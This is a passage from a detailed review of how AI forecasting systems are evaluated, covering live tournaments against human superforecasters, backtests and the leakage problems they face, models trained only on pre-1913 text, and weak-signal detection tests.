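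Good Judgment's second objection is that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. In randomised trials by the Good Judgment Project, the research programme behind the company's methods, teams consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment says in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that about eight superforecasters answered each question, whereas even a basic client job uses 16 or more. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that the benchmark is instead unfair to the models. It compares a single model with the median of a group, and a group's median usually beats its members. That complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

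These two objections suggest that the July result shows only that the best AI systems matched a small group of superforecasters who each forecast alone and once. ForecastBench was not designed to test whether the systems would match a superforecasting team at its best.

The third objection concerns the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute values market questions because they often require judgment about new, one-off events. Good Judgment replies that many of them, like the one about Messi and Ronaldo, are effectively dataset questions, and that its clients ask about emerging risks for which there is little data. AI developers also now know which data series the dataset questions come from and can prepare for them, whereas the superforecasters had not seen the questions before.

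### Copying the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Some models repeat that price. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, found that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

Weaker systems forecast much better when they are given the price. The institute runs its own simple baseline models both with and without it. According to Dominus, they score 51.5 on the index without the price, barely better than always answering 0.5, and 68.1 with it. A forecaster who submitted the price unchanged would score higher still, at 70.9.

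Dominus then compared 527 entrants with the market. After correcting for the number of tests, at a 5% false discovery rate, 442 did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better. Before the correction, two did significantly better. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 Brier points (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173 (p = 0.017). But about 90 entrants were not clearly worse than the market, and if none of them had any real edge, about two would still appear significantly better by chance.

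Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system should be judged without the correction because others had singled them out before the analysis. The argument holds for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison from the start. It is weaker for Cassi's system, because the institute had singled it out for its high score on many of the same questions.

On the other hand, the test was harder than Dominus's summary suggests. It compared forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, which was more accurate than the older price entrants saw, by an average of about 0.008 Brier points. Measured against the price they were shown, both Cassi's system and the superforecasters would have a larger lead. When Dominus asked about the choice, the institute replied that entrants have search tools and so should be compared with the up-to-date price. Dominus also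 acknowledges that the institute had already disclosed the advantage of seeing prices, and criticizes how others repeat the parity claim.

Cassi seems to start from the market price and improve on it. Good Judgment suspects that the top systems are only collecting market prices, but copying alone can't explain Cassi's rank. Its market index in August was 76.6, well above the 70.9 for the price shown and the 72.3 for the price on the due date. Bastani and colleagues describe an extra step in an earlier version of the system, in which a model reviewed any forecast that differed greatly from the market's. This step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. The superforecasters saw the price too, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

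Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on forecasting the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. An AI system matched the market but, according to its written reasons, relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's estimate stayed in the low 90s. But the test covers little more than a dozen decisions, because it began with the November 2024 decision and the Fed sets rates about eight times a year.

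In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports one founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Even a profit that large is compatible with Dominus's result, because a trader can choose to bet only when the price looks wrong, while ForecastBench scores every question. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room to improve on the price.

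### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

A better comparison would give current human forecasters and AI systems the same questions, let the humans confer, and hide the humans' forecasts from the AI systems. Metaculus does this in FutureEval, a series of tournaments for forecasting programs, or bots. A team of ten Metaculus Pros, chosen for their forecasting records, answers some of the same questions as the bots.

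*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 season, in which 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions. The Pros answered a random sample of these, and 99 of their questions counted. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. The questions opened between January and mid-April and resolved by the end of May, so the longest possible horizon was under five months.

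The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had the last hour and a half of that time. Metaculus formed the bot team from the ten bots with the highest total scores on questions that the Pros did not answer. This prevented it from picking bots that had merely been lucky against the Pros. Each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts for yes-or-no questions and the average for numerical ones.

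The head-to-head score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities the bot team and the Pro team gave to the actual outcome. If the bots gave it 60% and the Pros 70%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7) ≈ −15. An average of −20 on such questions means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, in relative terms. An average of −1.25 means about 1% less.

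| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Difference not significant (p = 0.935) |

The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four seasons and then almost caught up. Good Judgment wrote in July 2026, before the spring results were out, that Metaculus's Pros had led in every competition by a large margin. The spring interval is less than half as wide as the one a year earlier, on a similar number of questions (99 and 93). The gap between the teams' scores therefore varied much less from question to question, which suggests that the bots' individual forecasts, and not only their average score,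 had moved closer to the Pros'.

In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Winning more questions doesn't show that the Pros were more accurate, because a slightly overconfident forecaster also wins most questions narrowly and loses a few heavily.

The best humans still outperformed the bots individually. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that Pros took the top four places in summer and six of the top ten. Luck affects individual rankings more than it affects the team comparison, because the rankings have to sort so many entrants.

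Luck plays an even larger part in the Metaculus Cup, a public tournament open to humans and bots, because it has only about fifty questions. Humans came first and second in spring 2026, and a system from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests.

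### The role of scaffolds and ensembles

Each bot in these tournaments has a scaffold, the software around a language model that directs its searches, repeated runs and final answer. xAI used a simple scaffold for its ForecastBench entry. The model could search the web and run calculations, and the team averaged eight forecasts. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for each, filters the results by relevance and date, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning.

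Metaculus can estimate how much scaffolds contribute because it enters its own simple bots, which use roughly the same 30-line prompt with different models. These bots search the news, forecast five times and combine the answers. The best one placed second of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that fall and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. In fall 2025, the top five scaffolded bots beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question on a scale where an average forecaster scores zero. Simple bots were gaining about 0.9 points a month from better models, so *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that a good scaffold adds as much as about nine months of model progress.

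It is still unclear which parts of a scaffold matter most. Metaculus surveyed bot makers after the spring season and tested whether any of 33 features predicted a good score. None did after correcting for the number of tests. Of the 33, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for the final forecast correlated most strongly with performance. In all eight pairs of simple bots that differed only in how long the model reasoned, the bot that reasoned longer did better.

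Combining forecasts, known as ensembling, helps up to a point. The best bot of the spring season would have scored −4.51 against the Pros alone. Teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, but larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined. In summer, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

These systems' ranks provide little evidence about training methods that reward correct forecasts, because the systems combine several models, searches and corrections. Torchcast's entries led ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in July, but it combines models it trained itself with commercial ones, so its rank doesn't show how much the training helped.

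### The Kickstarter tournament

Csaszar and colleagues built their tournament around ranking investments, which is closer to a manager's work than predicting petrol prices. They used 30 US technology projects that were raising money from the public on Kickstarter. Each had a goal of at least $10,000 and had launched after the models' training data ended. Everyone made their forecasts between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the projects were still raising money, and the researchers deposited them in a public archive before the outcomes were known.

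To prevent entrants from looking projects up, a model condensed each one into an anonymous summary of about 500 words that left out the amount raised so far. The entrants saw two summaries at a time and predicted which project would raise more. They compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons. The number of comparisons a project won determined its rank.

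Each AI model made all 870 comparisons. The researchers also recruited managers online, excluded those who failed attention checks or seemed to have used AI, and kept 346. Each manager judged only three pairs, so the managers' ranking combines the opinions of many people. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without digital help.

The measure of accuracy was the rank correlation,

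ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n³ − n),

where n is the number of projects and d is the difference between a project's predicted and actual place. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. For 30 projects, that corresponds to a typical error of about six places. The best investor scored 0.45, or about nine places, and the worst scored 0.04, close to the twelve places expected from random order. The managers' pooled ranking scored 0.19.

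Gemini put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for the best investor. Its lead over the managers is statistically clear (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). The second comparison is also between the best of about 20 models and the best of three people, which gives the models more chances of a high score by luck. Not every leading model did well, and Anthropic's Claude models came near the bottom of the AI ranking. In a second sample of 26 projects, the strongest models again did well, though with lower correlations.

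The managers did much better on another measure, which took the total raised by the five most successful projects and calculated the share that an entrant's own top five captured. Their pooled choices captured 85%, against 50% for the best investor. But this result depends heavily on one project, which raised $481,926, or about 41% of the top five's total by the paper's figures. Anyone who left it out could capture at most 59%. Accordingly, twelve entrants scored above 83% and the rest scored below 50%.

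Combining human and AI judgment did not help. When the researchers merged the best investor's ranking with Gemini's, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. Merging Gemini's ranking with GPT-5 Mini's raised it to 0.77, but the gain was too small to be significant. The researchers combined only finished rankings, and no investor discussed a project with a model. The result is a reason to be wary of averaging a strong forecaster's ranking with a weaker one's, but Csaszar and colleagues say it does not rule out gains from humans and AI working together.

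They also accept that pattern-finding may work better on Kickstarter than on many strategic problems. The entrants all received the same well-organized information, the results came quickly, and no competitor or regulator reacted to the choice. By contrast, a company considering an acquisition must also predict how well it will manage the business afterwards.

### Longer horizons and unasked questions

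On short questions with precise definitions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as strong human forecasters. De Neufville attributes this largely to how much research an AI system can do in half an hour. For one Metaculus Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Thorough research helps most when the relevant evidence already exists, as it does for an election count or next month's inflation figure, but much of the evidence for a ten-year question has yet to appear.

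ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but Good Judgment notes that most of the questions resolved so far had the shortest horizons. The oldest ten-year questions will resolve in 2034.

Some habits that win short tournaments could be harmful when forecasting over longer periods. Metaculus prompts its simple bots to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice for questions lasting a few weeks, and 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring season resolved "no". Over a decade, however, it could lead to the mistake that Wack's team warned Shell's managers about.

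Forecasts of AI progress can go wrong even within a year or two. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of developments and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would that year solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics. AI then solved one. A single miss at 5% proves little, but Todd's comparison suggests a consistent error. An AI system that matches superforecasters may also underestimate progress when change speeds up, which is when strategic foresight matters most.

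The tournaments also don't test how well entrants choose questions, because the organisers set them. Entrants usually answer each question with a single probability. Planners also need answers to conditional questions, as Sarma and colleagues advise. Alexander reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions in tests the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier.

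Good Judgment has tried using models to write forecasting questions on complex topics. The models assumed data that did not exist, left the terms for deciding the outcome ambiguous, and missed the political context that would make a question useful. These were informal trials by one company, and newer models may do better, but none of the three tournaments would show whether they do. The choice of question affects how much a forecaster learns. In 1972, Shell's planners learned more by asking whether Saudi Arabia had any use for the money it would earn by pumping more oil than they would have from a typical tournament question, such as whether the price of oil would pass $3 by the end of the year.

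## Backtests on past events

In a backtest, a model forecasts past events using only information from before they happened. Researchers already know the outcomes, so they can score the forecasts the same day. They can also give the same questions to a new model months later, which a live tournament does not allow. But the test works only if the model does not know the outcomes. It may remember them from its training data or find them with its search tools.

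### What models remember and what searches return

The simplest way to try to stop a model from using its memory of past outcomes is to tell it to ignore everything it knows from after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this kind of instruction and concluded that it cannot reproduce real ignorance. The paper advises against testing a model on events from before its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends.

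*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) found that larger open models have memorized outcomes, which they can recall when the prompt includes a date. These memories did not measurably improve the models' estimates of economic figures when they worked as if in real time, but the test covered so few periods that it could easily have missed an improvement.

Search is the larger problem. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five models 61 questions about past events. The models scored between 48 and 69 out of 100 with the open web, but between 23 and 35 when a filter removed later information.

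Restricting searches by date does not solve this, because a page can keep its old date while its content changes. Chai and colleagues give the example of a Yahoo Finance page of historical share prices. It passes a date filter because it has existed for years, but its table includes the price the model is supposed to forecast. They therefore had a language model check every page. The checker has access to the correct answer and removes anything that reveals it, so it can also remove genuine predictions that turned out to be right. It once blocked a prediction of an award nomination that was published two days before the announcement. Some of the drop in scores may therefore come from lost evidence.

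### Bench to the Future

The company FutureSearch gives models a frozen archive instead of the live web. Its benchmark, Bench to the Future, has had two editions in 2026. The first, BTF-2, has 1,417 questions and an archive of 15 million documents that the company collected while the questions were still open.

BTF-2's search tool imitates Google. When a model enters a query, the tool runs a live Google search and drops any page that has no saved copy. A small language model then writes new previews from the saved text, because Google's own previews could contain later news. The tool returns the results in Google's usual format.

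This design still has one leak. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) point out that today's Google determines the order of the results. If an obscure politician has since become prime minister, old articles about them may now rank near the top. BTF-2's developers acknowledge the problem.

On BTF-2, FutureSearch's system had a Brier score of 0.119, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.130 and Grok 4.20 scored 0.165. The published figures imply that a forecaster who gave every question the same base rate would have scored about 0.20. FutureSearch also splits each score into calibration and refinement, or how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Grok was slightly better calibrated than Opus, but its refinement was about half as good.

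The latest edition, BTF-3, has 2,386 questions, each set in late April or May 2026 and resolved in the following months. Of these, 371 require a number rather than a yes or no, and they count three times as much in the combined score.

| Model | Training cutoff | BTF-3 score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 0.120 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.132 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | April 2026 | 0.135 |
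| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | February 2026 | 0.137 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | November 2025 (estimate) | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | 0.142 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | June 2025 (estimate) | 0.149 |
| GLM-5.3 | July 2025 (estimate) | 0.149 |

FutureSearch's own system again came first, at 0.116, but it combines several runs, including one by Opus 5. Models with later cutoffs tend to score better, but they are also newer and generally more capable, so the table cannot show how much the later data helped.

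Leakage is a bigger concern for Opus 5 than for the other models, because its training data runs into the month when the questions were set. FutureSearch therefore checked it in several ways.

Recall probes are direct questions to a model about recent events. Opus 5 got none of five hard-to-guess results from May 2026 right, including the winners of the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision, and it also missed the winner of April's Masters golf tournament. The company concluded that the model's usable memory fades around March. But with only five questions, a model that knew 30% of such results would still miss all five about 17% of the time, or slightly less often if it guessed at the ones it didn't know.

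Comparing results by the date questions resolved gives stronger evidence about whether Opus 5 saw outcomes in training, because it uses the whole benchmark. Opus 5's lead over other models was smaller on questions that resolved within days of late May than on those that resolved six weeks later. If it had seen the outcomes, its lead should have been largest on questions that resolved close to its cutoff.

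A confidence audit checks for suspiciously certain forecasts. Opus 5 gave fewer forecasts of 98% or more certainty than most of the other models. It was never both nearly certain and correct when all the other models disagreed.

In a trace audit, researchers read the model's searches and reasoning for signs of later knowledge. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on another forecasting system, gives instructions for having a language model do this. The auditing model reviews correct forecasts that were very confident and looks for signs such as future events described in the past tense. FutureSearch examined the questions on which Opus 5 beat the other models by the most. Every important source Opus 5 cited predated the question. On most of these questions, it correctly predicted that something would not happen by the deadline.

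Together, these checks make it unlikely that remembered outcomes explain Opus 5's lead. FutureSearch acknowledges that they cannot rule out a subtler advantage. A model trained on more recent news knows which people and disputes mattered that spring, so it can search more precisely even if it doesn't know how anything turned out.

### FABench

Researchers have to plan a frozen archive in advance, and a model can find only what they chose to save. Wang and colleagues built FABench, released in October 2026, to remove both limits. Its software can write questions for any past date its news archive covers. The first set has 287 yes-or-no questions, all posed as of 1 July 2026, with a median horizon of 62 days.

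Models search the live web and an archive of about 20 million news pages at the same time. The archived pages were saved before July, so they cannot contain later information. A language model checks each live page before the forecaster receives it. Unlike the checker of Chai and colleagues, this one is not given the question or the answer and judges only whether the text was public before 1 July. It withheld 16% of pages.

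Because the archive has no leaks, it can be used to measure how much the web search leaks. Searching the archive alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement that models gained from searching both the archive and the web. Web search alone beat the archive alone by at most 1.5 points on FABench's 100-point index, and some of that lead must come from company and government pages that the archive lacks.

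FABench also blocks access to prediction markets, so models cannot copy their prices. On the 54 questions that matched a Polymarket contract, six of the eight models with search scored between 1.8 points below and 2.7 points above the market price. This makes it less likely that AI systems match markets only by copying prices, but 54 questions are too few to rule that out.

On 76 questions, about a quarter of the set, the models' average Brier score was worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5, both with and without search. This looks worse than it is, because even an ideal forecaster will score worse than 0.25 on many questions. Someone who gives 75% to events that happen 75% of the time is on the wrong side of 0.5 on a quarter of the questions, and has an overall Brier score of 0.19. The best model here, GPT-6 Astra, scored about 0.17 overall.

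Before Disney's live-action *Moana* opened, the models gave it a 72% to 99% chance of earning more than $56.6 million in its first weekend. It earned $43.1 million, less than every published forecast. Search could not correct the error because it returned the industry's mistaken consensus. Models that found more pessimistic forecasts treated them as very unlikely.

In another case, the question was whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by mid-September. The models found the long production schedule of a gold coin and applied it to every Trump coin. They missed a $1 coin that the Mint released on a faster, unannounced schedule.

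Search helped when decisive evidence was already public. Without search, models predicted that the Bank of Korea would keep its interest rate unchanged in July, as it had for many months. When they could search, they found a split vote and the governor's guidance, and correctly predicted a rise.

### FutureSim and the problem of updating

In Bench to the Future and FABench, the model forecasts each question once, but planners have to revise their views as news arrives. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays the first three months of 2026 one day at a time. The model starts on 24 December 2025 with 330 open questions and about 7 million news articles. Each simulated day, it receives new articles and the answers to any questions that have resolved. It then decides which forecasts to revise before moving to the next day.

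The questions have no fixed options. The model proposes up to five possible answers and gives each a probability. Its skill score for a question is

1 − Σ(p − y)²,

where p is the probability of an answer and y is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The sum includes the correct answer even if the model never proposed it. A model that gives 60% to the right answer and 20% to a wrong one scores 1 − (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.80. One that gives 60% to a wrong answer and 10% to the right one scores 1 − (0.36 + 0.81) = −0.17. A model that offers no answer scores zero.

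The best model, GPT-5.5, ended with the right answer as its first choice on 25% of questions. The open models tested had negative skill scores in their standard scaffolds, so they would have scored higher by giving no answers. Even GPT-5.5 was often overconfident, assigning a probability of at least 50% to its first choice on 27% of the questions it got wrong.

Goel and colleagues then tested how well models recover from a poor start. They started every model from the first forecasts of the weakest model, Qwen3.6 Plus, and let each one revise them for three months. None reached a skill score of zero, although they had resolved questions showing that the forecasts were bad. Some models also treated their own earlier notes as facts.

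GPT-5.5 got 31.2% of questions right when it forecast each one from scratch in a separate session, one day before the question resolved. It got 24.8% right in a simulation where it revised its forecasts day by day with access to the same news. Some of that gap may come from the separate sessions, because in the simulation the model had to handle hundreds of questions at once. Still, if a model is monitoring a plan for years, asking it to reconsider the plan from the beginning now and then may work better than asking it only for updates.

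### Models trained only on old text

Like the training experiments, all these backtests have horizons of months at most, because their questions must be about events after the model's training cutoff. A few research groups have instead trained models only on old books and documents. A model trained only on text written through 1913 could, in principle, forecast the following twenty years, and researchers could grade its forecasts immediately.

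*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published between 1700 and 1913. Ranke-4B, from the University of Zurich, is a family of models with 4 billion parameters. According to daily.dev, the versions have training data that ends in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. Researchers could ask how likely a second world war was from several of these starting points and see whether the forecasts improve as the war approaches. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest of these models, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931.

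Nobody in these groups has yet reported a proper forecasting test. Luo and colleagues mention retrospective forecasting only as a future use. The closest attempt is a measure of surprise, for which Levine and colleagues gave Talkie short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. If a model assigns probability P to a text of n bytes, its surprise is

−log₂(P)/n

bits per byte. Talkie's surprise rose after its 1930 cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise for TypewriterLM on 2,344 events, while a modern model showed none.

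A model's surprise at a sentence is a poor substitute for a forecast, because it depends on wording as well as content. A sentence about a helicopter will surprise a model trained on text up to 1930 even if the event was predictable. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) measured the effect of vocabulary in models trained on Polish text up to 1918. For the largest model, surprise was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on later words than on words of the period. A fairer test would compare two sentences that use the same words but describe opposite outcomes, such as one country invading another and the reverse.

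Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* criticises Talkie's announcement for making claims about prediction without the evidence others would need to reproduce them, though Levine and colleagues do call their test an early attempt. The technology news site The Decoder describes a more informal trial, in which nobody scored Talkie's answers. The answers, which read like scenarios, expressed doubt that there would be a second world war and described a 2026 of steamships, railways and penny novels.

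Leakage affects these models too. Talkie can reproduce some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, even though it described the war as unlikely in an answer to The Decoder. A single answer that shows no knowledge of later events therefore doesn't prove that the training data has a clean cutoff.

Later knowledge often enters the training data through misdated documents. TypewriterLM correctly answered questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to long-running serials that the library catalogue had dated by their first year. In the Polish archive, Kocur found 13 scans from modern lending collections, none of which the catalogue's date field had flagged. In an online exchange between vintermann and DGoettlich (2025), a Ranke-4B developer said the team drops documents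 with doubtful dates and uses the latest date when several are possible.

Later knowledge can also enter a model when it is taught to answer questions. Levine and colleagues had Claude grade Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this gave Talkie some modern habits. Luo and colleagues instead limited TypewriterLM's training answers to common function words and words from a source passage written before 1914. In a test of 1,744 events, no version of TypewriterLM showed clear knowledge of more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff. But the best version recalled only 6.2% of the earlier events by the same strict standard, so it may have later knowledge that the test didn't detect.

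### A twenty-year test from 1913

To test scenarios, researchers could ask a 1913 model 100 times to describe the most important changes in the world over the next twenty years. For each development on a fixed list, they would treat the share of answers that include it as the model's probability that it will happen. The shares below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Development by the end of 1933 | Share of answers | Happened? | Squared error |
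|---|---|---|---|
| War among most of Europe's great powers | 0.50 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Fall of the Russian monarchy | 0.20 | Yes | 0.64 |
| Women vote in British parliamentary elections | 0.80 | Yes | 0.04 |
| Trains run under the English Channel | 0.40 | No | 0.16 |
| Airships carry most transatlantic passengers | 0.30 | No | 0.09 |

The Brier score is the average of the last column, 0.236, which is slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 0.5 every time. But planners usually want a few contrasting scenarios, so they may care more about whether a development appears in at least one of them. If the fall of the Russian monarchy appears in 20% of answers, a random set of six will include it with probability 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%, and a set of 100 will almost certainly include it. Researchers must therefore fix the number of scenarios beforehand, or a model could succeed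 by writing more of them.

Hindsight in choosing the questions can distort this test even if the model knows nothing of later events. The list includes a question about the Russian monarchy because the monarchy fell. If researchers listed only events that happened, the model's score would worsen to 0.31, while a forecaster who gave 90% to everything would score an almost perfect 0.01. On the full list, that forecaster scores 0.33, which is worse than the model. The event collections used to test Talkie and TypewriterLM contain only events that happened and that someone later thought worth recording.

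Researchers could instead take questions from 1913 sources, such as bills before parliament or treaties due for renewal. FABench applies this principle imperfectly to modern news. The agents that wrote its questions on geopolitics, sport, culture, health and weather could search the open web after the forecast date. An earlier FABench set also includes Polymarket questions with deadlines up to 671 days after March 2026. Any question in the set with a deadline that far off must have been settled early, usually because the event happened, so its inclusion is a clue to the answer. Questions from period sources would also rarely cover developments that nobody expected, which are often the ones a planner most needs to consider.

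The surviving texts also reflect choices by people who knew what came later. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that archives reflect selective production and preservation. A pamphlet that correctly warned of war may have been more likely to be reprinted, kept and scanned than one that predicted peace, which would make such warnings look more common in 1913 than they were. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from Harvard Library's collections, and Luo and colleagues list no newspaper collection among their sources. Kocur's Polish collection lacks the national library's holdings of the period press. Training text like this may omit the small news items in which early signs of change appear.

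Graders also know what happened. If a scenario mentions "tension in the Balkans", a modern reader may count it as a prediction of the First World War, although there had been two Balkan wars by the end of 1913. Loose criteria can also raise scores. When Luo and colleagues accepted any correct detail about an event without requiring the right year, the share of earlier events that TypewriterLM appeared to recall rose from 6.2% to 20.3%. Researchers could write the criteria before reading any scenarios and have graders compare each scenario with both the true history and several invented ones. If the scenarios match the invented histories as well as the true one, they are too vague to count as foresight.

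Even a careful test would cover only one sequence of events. Many developments on the list would depend on the war, just as many forecasts for 1975 depended on the oil embargo.

### Strong models or long tests

The models that forecast best have the shortest clean test periods. Claude Opus 5 can be tested only on events since May 2026, while TypewriterLM can be tested on more than a century of events. But TypewriterLM scores only 36% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense where guessing scores 25%, while a modern model with about half as many parameters scores 66%. Talkie also does worse than a model of the same design that its developers trained on modern web text using the same amount of compute.

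*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Models trained on old text were the best at recognising which answers fit the period, but they were worse than commercial models at writing answers. This weakness matters especially for scenarios, so researchers may learn more by asking a model trained on text up to 1913 to choose between possible futures than by asking it to describe them.

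A poor result from such a model would be hard to interpret. Yakura and colleagues point out that no available comparison model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff. If TypewriterLM failed to predict the war, the cause could be the long horizon, the model's small size, badly scanned text or the shortage of newspapers. If leakage could be ruled out, a good result would be more informative, because it would show that even a weak model can find useful signs of change in old text.

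Larger historical models would help, but there is only so much old text to train them on. Levine and colleagues estimated in April 2026 that they could collect enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is much weaker than the models companies now use.

A middle course is to use a series of models with a new training cutoff every year, which several groups have built. Kocur describes one such series, ChronoGPT, with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. A model with a 2016 cutoff could be tested on ten-year questions that have now resolved, in modern English and with plenty of digital news to search. According to Luo and colleagues, the largest models in these series have about 4 billion parameters, so they too are much weaker than the systems a planner would use today.

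## Tests of weak-signal detection

Unlike a forecaster in a tournament or backtest, a model that scans for weak signals has no question to start from.

Interest in weak signals grew out of the oil crisis. *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (Ansoff, 1975) pointed out that most of the companies caught by the crisis already had modern forecasting and planning systems. Ansoff later described three filters that a signal must pass before a company acts on it, summarised in *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight* (Ilmola and Kuusi, 2006). The surveillance filter is how the company collects information. The mentality filter is what managers already believe, because they tend to discard whatever doesn't fit. The power filter is the managers who delay or ignore news that would make them less important.

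Ilmola and Kuusi use the futurist Michel Godet's definition of a weak signal as a barely noticeable factor of change that will later become a strong trend. By this definition, nobody can be sure something is a weak signal until the trend arrives, so every test relies on hindsight. They also note that a wider filter lets in more noise along with the signals that matter.

### How a model scans

Older scanning programs mostly counted words. One common method flags keywords that are still rare but spreading quickly, and later methods look for small, growing topics or unusual patterns in networks. *C-Unseen* (Lairgi, Moncla and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model instead. The system first turns sources into short, dated facts. For each period, the model summarises what most of the facts are about and picks out any that conflict with the summary.

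Many of these oddities will mean nothing. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) distinguishes noise, such as a random fluctuation in the data, from a blip, which is a real but brief change of little importance. C-Unseen therefore stores each oddity and raises an alert only if a later fact continues the same thread.

In January 2024, OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from the prohibited uses in its policy. It didn't announce the change, and only one outlet reported it. This weak signal was as easy to dismiss as Sheikh Yamani's remark about leaving oil in the ground. Six days later, the company confirmed that it was working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the US military's research agency. In June 2025, it won a defence contract reportedly worth $200 million.

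Lairgi and colleagues tested the system on 773 facts about OpenAI from 2015 to 2025, nearly all from past versions of its Wikipedia page. They looked for early signs of five major events, including the defence contract. An alert counted as correct if it came before the event and shared enough distinctive words with the event's known precursors. At the strictest setting, C-Unseen detected an average of 4.2 of the five events, compared with 1.4 for the best older method. It raised about 50 alerts per run, of which 16% were correct. When the model was instead given all the facts to date at once, it detected all five events but raised about 190 alerts, of which only 7% were correct.

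The test is limited because it covers only five events at one company. The researchers also added 16 facts by hand because Wikipedia had not recorded them at the time, so people who knew the outcomes chose part of the evidence. To check whether the model was recalling OpenAI's history, they replaced all names with invented ones. The system still caught 4.2 events on average, but the share of correct alerts fell to about 12%. That drop is about as large as the variation between runs. It may also have a cause other than recall, since a model that doesn't know an organisation is a defence agency can't see why its interest conflicts with a ban on military use.

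### BackTrend

In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a larger test from scientific papers. They started with 25 mature topics in AI and machine learning, such as large language models, and looked for research directions that were obscure in 2019 and grew before 2024. The topics they treated as mature come from a European Commission report by Eulaerts, Grabowska and Bergamini (2025), which lists them among 221 weak signals detected in 2024.

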